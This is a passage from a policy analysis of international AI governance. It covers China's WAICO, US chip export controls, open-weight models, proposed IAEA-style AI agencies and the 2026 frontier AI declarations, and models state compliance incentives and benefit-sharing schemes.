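The agreement's stated aim is to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Published accounts mention no duty to test models, report accidents or accept inspections, and no procedure for cutting off a member. The training places are for developing countries in general, so a country need not join to receive them. Therefore q equals p in the compliance condition, (p − q) × B > C, as it does for the proposed UN fund.

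Accounts differ on what Chinese officials mean by safety. Xi's speech called for monitoring and emergency response systems, and a leading AI safety researcher joked at the conference that the remarks "could have been written by me", Graylin, Triolo and colleagues report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. But Graylin's contacts close to Chinese regulators described safety mainly as information control, meaning that AI should not produce politically sensitive content. They paid less attention to biological and chemical weapons. AI companies largely ignored the risk of losing control of a system, although some Chinese safety institutes are taking it more seriously. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) similarly interprets "human control" as control by Communist Party bodies.

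Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 fears that WAICO will make state control of information look like normal international practice. Blablová thinks WAICO could help by encouraging better testing, because some leading Chinese models are easier than Western ones to talk into giving harmful answers. Graylin thinks China intends WAICO to rival the UN's efforts, but that WAICO's work would fit well with them. He recommends that other governments send observers and help write WAICO's testing standards. This would require little of them, and WAICO's Council can admit them as observers.

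### What the United States sells, and on what terms

China has less computing power to share. According to Graylin and colleagues, Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and Chinese developers still train their best models largely on foreign chips accessed through partners abroad. The United States decides who may buy most of those chips. A company needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell the most advanced ones to China and, since October 2023, to many other countries, including the Gulf states.

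In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to turn these licences into a worldwide system. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most of the rest, about 120 countries, faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over several years. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply. In the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department aimed to have a replacement ready by the end of September, Graylin reports, while Congress considered a bill to tighten controls on sales to hostile countries.

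Trump preferred to sell more, and in July 2025 he signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Under it, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications for uses such as farming or health care. Government agencies can support a sale with loans, guarantees or insurance. The order was meant to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from adversaries. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, offered the package to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Buyers still have to pay, so the programme suits countries with money or good credit better than those the UN fund is meant for.

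The biggest deals so far are with the Gulf states. In May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. In return, the UAE agreed to bring its national security rules closer to America's, stop American technology from reaching third countries, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In November the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. At roughly $30,000 a chip, each company's allowance was worth over $1 billion, a third of what the UN wants for all poorer countries combined.

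These conditions do change behaviour. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The benefit was very large and no other supplier could match it, so q was low. South Korea made a similar choice in the 1970s when it cancelled its plutonium plant to keep American support.

But the conditions concern security and loyalty more than the dangers of AI itself. A recipient has to keep chips away from China, protect its data centres from theft and report on its customers. None of the published terms would require it to test a model for dangerous abilities, limit a training run or disclose an accident. There is some overlap, since criminal groups find it harder to use a data centre whose operator knows its customers. A country could still run reckless AI projects without breaking the published terms.

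Governments can also loosen export terms for political reasons. In 2026 the United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the UAE after the Emirates supported it in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. India's 2008 exemption from nuclear trade rules had a similar motive.

American supply is not entirely dependable either. Blablová points to rapidly changing policies, including a brief period when foreigners' access to Anthropic's models required export licences, and thinks China may look like the more predictable partner. This lowers p in the compliance condition for anyone relying on the United States.

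### Models that come without conditions

At the UN's July dialogue in Geneva, China presented its cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as a public good that could narrow global inequality, while the United States warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model just before the Shanghai conference. Kimi K3 ranked in the top three on one index of model performance and cost much less to run than its leading American rivals. Chatham House reports nearly a billion downloads of the Qwen models from Alibaba, another Chinese company. That figure is worldwide and counts downloads rather than users, so it does not measure how much the models benefit poorer countries.

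Individual projects provide better evidence. The Ugandan non-profit Sunbird AI adapted Qwen to work in more than 30 Ugandan languages. In Kenya, Jacaranda Health built a Swahili model on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, to help answer text messages from pregnant women and new mothers. Neither organisation needed permission from a government or an international body.

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere, and that DeepSeek had about half the market in Belarus and Cuba, where the main American chatbots are not officially available. Microsoft sells a competing product, and its figures mostly reflect use of DeepSeek's free app, which DeepSeek could switch off. But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so others could keep running them.

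Running a large model still takes hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100s, an older but widely used chip. Those chips would cost perhaps half a million dollars, before electricity and staff. A ministry in a poor country would more likely run a smaller model on an ordinary server or pay a foreign cloud company, which can refuse service. Downloading is therefore a stronger outside option for Brazil than for Malawi.

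The free models also bring risks. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The center is part of a government that wants people to buy American products, and newer models may do better. Regardless of the exact figures, anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

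China may stop giving away its best models. In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. The heads of Chinese AI companies told Graylin they had felt no pressure to impose such limits. He suggests that the companies may not yet know, that officials may disagree, or that the limits may be narrower than a general ban.

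Low profits could lead Chinese developers to stop releasing open models, just as a ban would. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, points out that a company cannot charge much for a model that everyone can run, and Chinese developers are earning little profit. But foreign customers supply a growing share of their revenue, which gives them a reason to stay open. American companies, including Nvidia, have also begun to publish strong open models, so users would have other sources if Chinese developers stopped.

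### What this does to q

The effect on q depends on the kind of benefit, because models, training and chips are not equally easy to get elsewhere. Suppose an international body offers a country a package worth 100, with models worth 40, training and advice worth 20, and advanced chips worth 40. As in the earlier examples, the country gives up 30 by keeping its safety commitment and has a 0.9 chance of receiving the package if it does. The table gives its chance of getting each part of the package after breaking the commitment. The numbers are guesses guided by the evidence on how freely each benefit is available.

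| Situation | Models | Training | Chips | q overall | (p − q) × B | Does the state comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival offers as they are now | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 12 | No |
| Chip suppliers also require the safety commitment | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 32 | Yes, barely |
| Companies stop publishing their best models | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 30 | No |
| Both changes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 50 | Yes |

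As things stand, a country loses very little by breaking its commitments. At a q of 0.78, the institution's package would have to be worth more than 250 for the country to comply. Bringing chip suppliers into the arrangement would do more to secure compliance than any plausible increase in the budget. In the third row, the gain exactly equals the cost, so a slightly lower cost would be enough to make the country comply.

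A country's q also depends on which benefits it wants. A country with no large data centre has little use for advanced chips, so it can get nearly everything it wants elsewhere and its q is even higher. Chips make up most of the UAE's package. An institution that could influence chip sales would therefore have real leverage over the UAE and almost none over Malawi.

### Undercut conditions or better bargains

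Research on development aid supports the worry that rival offers weaken conditions. Thad Dunning (2004) found that Western aid to African governments was associated with democratic reform only after the Cold War, when donors no longer had to fear that recipients would turn to the Soviet Union. Diego Hernandez (2017) found that World Bank loans to African countries between 1980 and 2013 carried 15 per cent fewer conditions for each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid to the recipient. The World Bank seems to have competed by asking for less, and an AI institution might do the same.

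Recipient governments may see this as progress, since many of them regarded the World Bank's conditions as intrusive and often wrong. Competition between the United States and China gives them a choice, and some are dealing with both sides. Kazakhstan announced a $2 billion deal for Nvidia chips in November 2025, and eight months later its president offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office. Kenya signed the American health agreement and also joined WAICO. The American export programme exists largely because Washington did not want other countries to depend on China, so even countries that will never buy a Chinese chip have gained something from the rivalry.

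Their freedom has limits. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said the country would run a national AI system on Huawei chips, and the minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. It still became a founding member of WAICO a year later. Washington apparently tolerates countries taking Chinese training and open models but is stricter about chips. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign construction loans, and asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese standards by default. Buyers of a complete American package could likewise end up tied to American standards, because replacing any one part would be expensive.

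The case for giving recipients bargaining power is strongest when a condition mainly affects them, such as a rule about their budgets. A safety commitment also protects people in other countries, who have no say when two suppliers compete by dropping it. This concern is weaker for most poor countries because they cannot train frontier models, and they would gain more from faster access to cheap AI than anyone else would gain from the conditions.

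It matters more in the few countries that host very large data centres. Chinese developers train their leading models partly on computers abroad, so requiring host countries to report unusually large training runs would cover some Chinese projects as well as American ones. The Commerce Department already requires customer reports as a condition of its licences, so it could add this requirement without a new treaty or fund. But the host countries would see it as an American rule, and it might speed up the move to Huawei's chips, over which Washington has much less control.

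## Proposals for an international AI agency

American export licences already provide chips in return for promises, but the US government alone sets the terms, and most of the promises concern China. Several researchers want an international agency to run a broader exchange, giving countries a share of AI's benefits if they promise to control dangerous systems. In autumn 2026, some governments began asking for roughly this kind of agency. Nobody has founded one, and the people designing it have given much more thought to inspections than to who would pay.

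### What each design would exchange

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a pact led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep advanced chips, cloud computing and risky model weights away from non-members. The countries that expect to gain most from AI would have to contribute. Recipients would help decide what they received, and a country that broke the rules could lose access to the group's chips and software.

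*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency with the IAEA's double mandate, to spread the technology and to check that nobody uses it unsafely. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that failed the agency's checks. Belfield argues that the threat of losing access to chips would last because they go out of date too quickly for a country to stockpile.

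Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty covering AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Governments' AI safety institutes would examine every such model. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to pause development. The proposal includes no payments, although Scholefield and colleagues consider shared benefits and trade access to be the most promising incentives for joining.

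The strictest design is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anyone built it with today's methods. The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations. Members would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to a site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take two years of continuous use to reach the training limit. The rule would also affect countries that only want to run AI models. Running the Chinese model Kimi K3, for example, takes about 18 H100s, so a country that wanted to run it would have to admit inspectors.

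| Design | Who pays | What members share | What they promise | How others find a breach | What a rule-breaker loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | States that gain most from AI | Access to models, computing power, training, cash | Safety rules at home; no risky exports to outsiders | Inspections, reviews by other members, intelligence | Chips and software |
| Belfield | No budget given | Skills, computing power, joint projects | Agreed rules for large training runs | Remote checks, audits, later inspections | New advanced chips |
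| Scholefield and colleagues | Not stated | Nothing in the provisions | Outside tests; a pause if the risk is too high | Records of chip sales, satellites, inspections | Permission to go on training the model |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | All members, on a scale like the UN's | Supervised use of chips; voluntary help with safe AI | No training above the limit | Chip registers, cameras, whistleblowers, surprise inspections | Chips, then trade; as a last resort, attack |

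*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) starts with the countries that stand to miss out on AI's benefits. It defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistribution of AI's earnings, transfer of technology and skills, and steps to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It offers tools for governments rather than a design for a single agency. It also sets out what poorer countries would need before they could make much use of shared technology.

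The proposals differ most on whether to include China. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it, and O'Keefe would build the pact around democracies while leaving open whether others could join. An agency without China would still include nearly all the leading chip suppliers. But it would leave out a country whose companies build some of the most capable models, and which offers other countries models and training without conditions. Scholefield and colleagues want both the United States and China in the treaty, which would require Washington to give a rival some say over chips that the United States now largely controls.

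The book's draft treaty has a 15-member council in which each member has one vote, so a majority could order an inspection in the United States or China over that country's objection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, deals with this problem in a later proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The proposal would start with a council of only those two countries, and each could use its own intelligence-gathering to check on the other. This gives smaller countries much less influence, but the United States and China are more likely to accept it.

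### What an agency would cost

Curl compared six things that an AI body might do with what existing institutions spend.

| Function | Yearly cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million | AI changes faster than the climate, so the body would need frequent reports and paid experts |
| Coordinating policy | $50 million to $500 million | Governments do not want to give up decisions |
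| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million | There are many developers, unless the rules cover only the few richest |
| Managing crises | $100 million to $1 billion | Each sector needs its own response |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion | Companies outbid governments for chips and staff |
| Sharing benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion | Some regions first need reliable internet |

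A body that did all six would cost between $2.2 billion and $22 billion a year, with about 90 per cent going to joint research and benefit sharing. Belfield's agency, with its double mandate, would cost at least $1 billion a year if it shared benefits on the scale Curl has in mind. The inspection half would cost no more than $500 million, roughly the size of the IAEA's regular budget, which pays for inspections and much else.

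Curl expects politics to be a bigger obstacle to enforcement than money. The United States and a few allies already control the chip supply chain, so they can write export rules themselves and have little reason to defer to an agency. People could also misjudge who holds power in the agency if they look only at its price. Under the draft treaty's scale, the United States and China would owe about two-fifths of the budget unless the council capped their shares. Inspectors most need to watch these two countries, which could withhold their payments, as members have done to the IAEA.

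Curl recommends that the agency be able to do its main work without voluntary contributions. It could suspend services such as model evaluations, emergency help or shared computing power for members that refuse to pay, while making allowances for members that cannot. For example, during its debt crisis in 2011, Greece could not afford both its membership fee for CERN, the European physics laboratory, and its own research institutes, so CERN suspended the fee for a time.

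### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Belfield bases much of the nuclear comparison on how few companies make the essential equipment. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. The most advanced AI chips also make up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made worldwide, so an agency could track them and ignore ordinary computers.

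Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argued in 2023 and 2024 that governments do not agree on AI's dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that testing models will produce the missing evidence of danger, that training them requires huge, visible data centres, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. The point about data centres is the strongest of these replies. The favourable assessments mostly concern the IAEA's inspections, however, and the agency rarely withheld its help.

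A more serious difference is that the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling as researchers find better methods. For decades the IAEA has treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and it can plan inspections around that number. AI has no equivalent number, and the thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Belfield concedes that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to train models across many small sites.

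The draft treaty tries to prevent this by restricting the research itself, including work on more efficient training and on training with ordinary hardware. Its inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. This would close a gap, but few governments would let foreign officials monitor their scientists in return for a share of AI's benefits. In the compliance condition, (p − q) × B > C, the cost C would rise for every country with a serious computer science department.

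O'Keefe points out that chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Access to chips is therefore worth more to most countries than anything the IAEA can give them, so B is larger. But cutting off a country's chips would also hurt its hospitals and companies, so governments might hesitate to do it. A state that expected them to hesitate would put q higher.

Time is also short. The IAEA opened in 1957 and had no standard agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material until the early 1970s. An AI agency that took as long would start work in about 2040. The draft treaty lets the agency's director change some limits immediately, but the changes last no more than 30 days unless the council approves them.

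### The calls of autumn 2026

Governments made three attempts at international AI rules in ten weeks. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway, Finland and 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing before companies release a model, and for UN members to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

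The other signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya and South Africa had joined China's AI organisation two months earlier, so membership there does not rule out support for outside testing. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch signature matters more than the country's size suggests because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

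The September statement asks governments not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and to make sure every region has scientific capacity and trusted testing. It mentions no funding for either.

On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris and published a declaration that both countries and AI companies signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Early counts differ because the declaration stayed open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), and the number of leaders had doubled to 18 by the Bridgetown summit two weeks later. The American treasury secretary,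 Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

The companies promised to disclose known risks, to support independent testing "where appropriate", and to build ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. The signatories will publish their less sensitive evaluation results in a common format, which would give poorer countries information they could not afford to produce. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and it sets no shared limit on risk.

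France, Japan and Britain, all missing in September, signed in Paris. But the Paris text no longer includes a call for an international institution. Signatories commit only to exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. The text also provides no budget, and its "clear incentives" are for putting safety first when designing models, not for countries that join.

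Britain's Manchester Compact is the most recent proposal. Burnham wants the G20 to agree in 2027 that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts must be able to check them, and that bad actors must not get hold of the technology. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The compact does not have a text yet, so nobody has signed it.

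Unlike the other two initiatives, the G20 includes both the United States and China. It decides by consensus, so either could block the compact. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on Politico's coverage, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

Burnham offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, but no money for an international body. At home, Britain's latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-based cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. That is more than Curl's highest estimate for a year of international enforcement, so a handful of governments could easily pay for inspectors if they wanted to.

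### Paying the wrong countries

Many people who accept the need for an agency still doubt that benefits should be part of the bargain. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most of the danger from frontier AI comes from companies in a few rich countries, above all the United States and China.
2. Those companies and governments already have AI's benefits, so a share of the benefits cannot persuade them to accept limits.
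3. The countries that would value a share mostly cannot build frontier models.
4. An agency that paid for safety commitments would therefore buy promises that cost little to keep and prevent little harm.

The claim that the danger is concentrated in a few countries is hard to dispute at present. Scher and colleagues describe the United States and China as the centres of most frontier development. The claim may become less true, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability is falling. It is also less true of misuse, since a criminal can use a model in a country that could never have trained it.

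Rich countries do not need to be paid in money. Even the top of Curl's range for sharing benefits, $10 billion, equals only about 3 per cent of what the four largest American spenders planned to invest in 2025. But the United States and China each lack assurance that the other is not racing ahead in secret, and an agreement could supply it. Scher and colleagues build their proposal around each country restraining itself in return for the other doing the same. An agency could help with inspections for hundreds of millions of dollars, without sharing benefits with anyone.

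The third step has exceptions, such as the Gulf states that are buying advanced chips. But for countries like Malawi, the conclusion follows if the agency gets only a promise not to build frontier models in return. Defenders of the exchange reply that countries could promise something else.

### What payment could still buy

Countries could widely adopt common standards. If every country accepted the same tests, a developer could not escape them by moving its customers or offices. The certification system proposed by Trager and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues describe, would require certified countries to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them.

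Paying poorer countries to adopt the rules would add little to the pressure on companies to comply, because most of it comes from the large markets. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries together produce less than a tenth of the world's output, and a company that could sell in America, Europe, China and Japan could ignore them. Payments would still make the rules seem fairer, and a body that included 150 countries would be harder for its members to abandon than one with 20. These gains are worthwhile, but they are political and hard to measure.

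Payment might also persuade countries not to host developers that others have turned away. Belfield calls countries that do host them "compute havens", by analogy with tax havens. A poorer country's promise not to host them could matter a great deal, because a developer could otherwise train a dangerous model there without having to tell anyone.

Money is a weak tool for this purpose. Suppose a government expects to earn $500 million a year by hosting an unregulated developer. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, a cash benefit would have to exceed $714 million a year to outweigh that. Paying one country that much would use up most of the smallest benefit-sharing budget in Curl's range. Chips work better, because a host that cannot import them has nothing to offer the developer. Refusing to sell chips to countries that break the rules makes the breach less profitable, so C falls and the agency does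 not need to offer as much.

The American rule that sorted countries into three groups came close to this. It also regulated where companies could store the weights of advanced models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But the United States wrote the rule alone and soon dropped it, whereas ending an arrangement like the Secure Chips Agreement would require several supplier countries to agree. Belfield expects the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent such limits. They could turn to Chinese chips, if Huawei could make enough.

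Another reply is that an agency should buy promises early from countries that cannot yet build dangerous systems but may be able to later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, some other country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A pact between the two leaders would therefore soon depend on promises from third countries, even though those promises seem worthless today.

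Most non-nuclear members of the NPT joined before they had any serious weapons programme, and nearly all have kept their word. An early promise is easy to make, but a country also needs a reason to keep it once breaking it becomes attractive. Suppose a country would gain only 5 by breaking the promise today, because it cannot train a frontier model, but 60 in ten years' time. A package worth 50 more to the country if it complies than if it cheats would be enough now but not in ten years. The agency would need to increase the benefit as the temptation grew, or use the intervening years to make cheating harder, for instance by registering chips and familiarising inspectors with the country's data centres.

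The most ambitious reply is that sharing the gains could make the race itself less dangerous. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. One of them can raise its chance of winning by 0.2 if it skips safety work, but it would then expect to lose 15 through accidents. Skipping adds 20 to its expected winnings, which is more than 15, so it skips. If both had agreed that the winner would keep 70 and give the loser 30, winning would be worth only 40 more than losing. Skipping would then add only 8, so the rival would do the safety work. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) found a related result in a formal model where teams took more risks the more they minded someone else winning.

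This argument does answer the objection, because it concerns the countries and companies that create the danger. But the rivals would have to share with each other, and a $3 billion fund for poorer countries does nothing to narrow the gap between the United States and China. A country that had just won a decisive lead would also have the least reason to keep its promise to share it, and nobody could force it to. Some of what rivals are competing for, such as military advantage, is also hard to divide.

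### Sharing that spreads the danger

Benefits that reach the right countries may still help them cause harm. O'Keefe warns that a country could join an agreement, collect computing power and model weights, then leave and keep them. The nuclear programme had the same problem with fuel-cycle assistance, and model weights are even easier to keep.

The simplest reply is to share benefits that the supplier can switch off, such as API or cloud access, or that carry little risk, such as money and models adapted for farming or translation. But recipients may value these benefits less. A government that wants its own AI will not be satisfied with an account that a foreign company can close, so a lower q comes with a lower B.

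Belfield suggests changes to the chips themselves. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data, so that a buyer could run models on them but not link thousands together to train a new one. Chips could also slow down or stop unless their electronic certificate was regularly renewed. An agency could then withdraw a benefit after delivery, which the IAEA could never do with the skills it taught.

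O'Keefe cautions that nobody knows how well such controls would stand up to a determined government. A country would also have to trust whoever issued the certificates not to turn off its hospitals' computers in a trade dispute. Requiring several governments to agree before cutting a country off would reduce that fear, but it would also make a real breach harder to punish, because one friendly government could refuse.

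Some defenders of sharing reply that it adds little danger because anyone can already download capable models. That is fair for older models, but not for the best chips or models that developers keep to themselves.

### Windfall profits as a source of money

AI companies might fund an agency's benefits if governments won't. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", a contract in which a developer would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Under one illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing until its yearly profit reached 0.1 per cent of world economic output (now about $110 billion). It would then give away 1 per cent of profits between that threshold and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent of world output, and 50 per cent of any profits beyond that.

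A company with $500 billion in profit would pay $3.9 billion, somewhat more than the UN wants for its whole AI fund. A company with $2 trillion in profit would pay about $190 billion. Payments start at $110 billion in profit, which only a handful of companies in any industry have ever passed, so the clause would raise almost no money while governments are negotiating.

This is deliberate, because a company gives up very little by signing while huge profits seem unlikely, and it might accept terms that it would fight later. No leading developer appears to have signed such a clause. If one did, the clause could be an enforceable contract, which most donors don't offer, but a company worth trillions could afford to contest or renegotiate it.

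OpenAI's history shows how such a promise can change. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised any excess to the non-profit that controlled the company. In 2025 it restructured, removed the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth some $130 billion. That may be the better deal for charity, because the shares have value now and returns might never have reached the cap. But the company's leaders, its investors and the attorneys general of two American states settled the terms, and no poorer country took part.

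A windfall fund would make little difference to the companies' behaviour, because they would owe the money whether or not their models were safe. It could influence recipient countries if the contract limited payments to those in good standing with an inspection agency. Independent trustees would have fewer allies to protect than the governments on the IMF's board, which might keep q low. But they would still depend on the agency to tell them who had broken the rules, and the fund would depend on a few companies becoming richer than any company has been.
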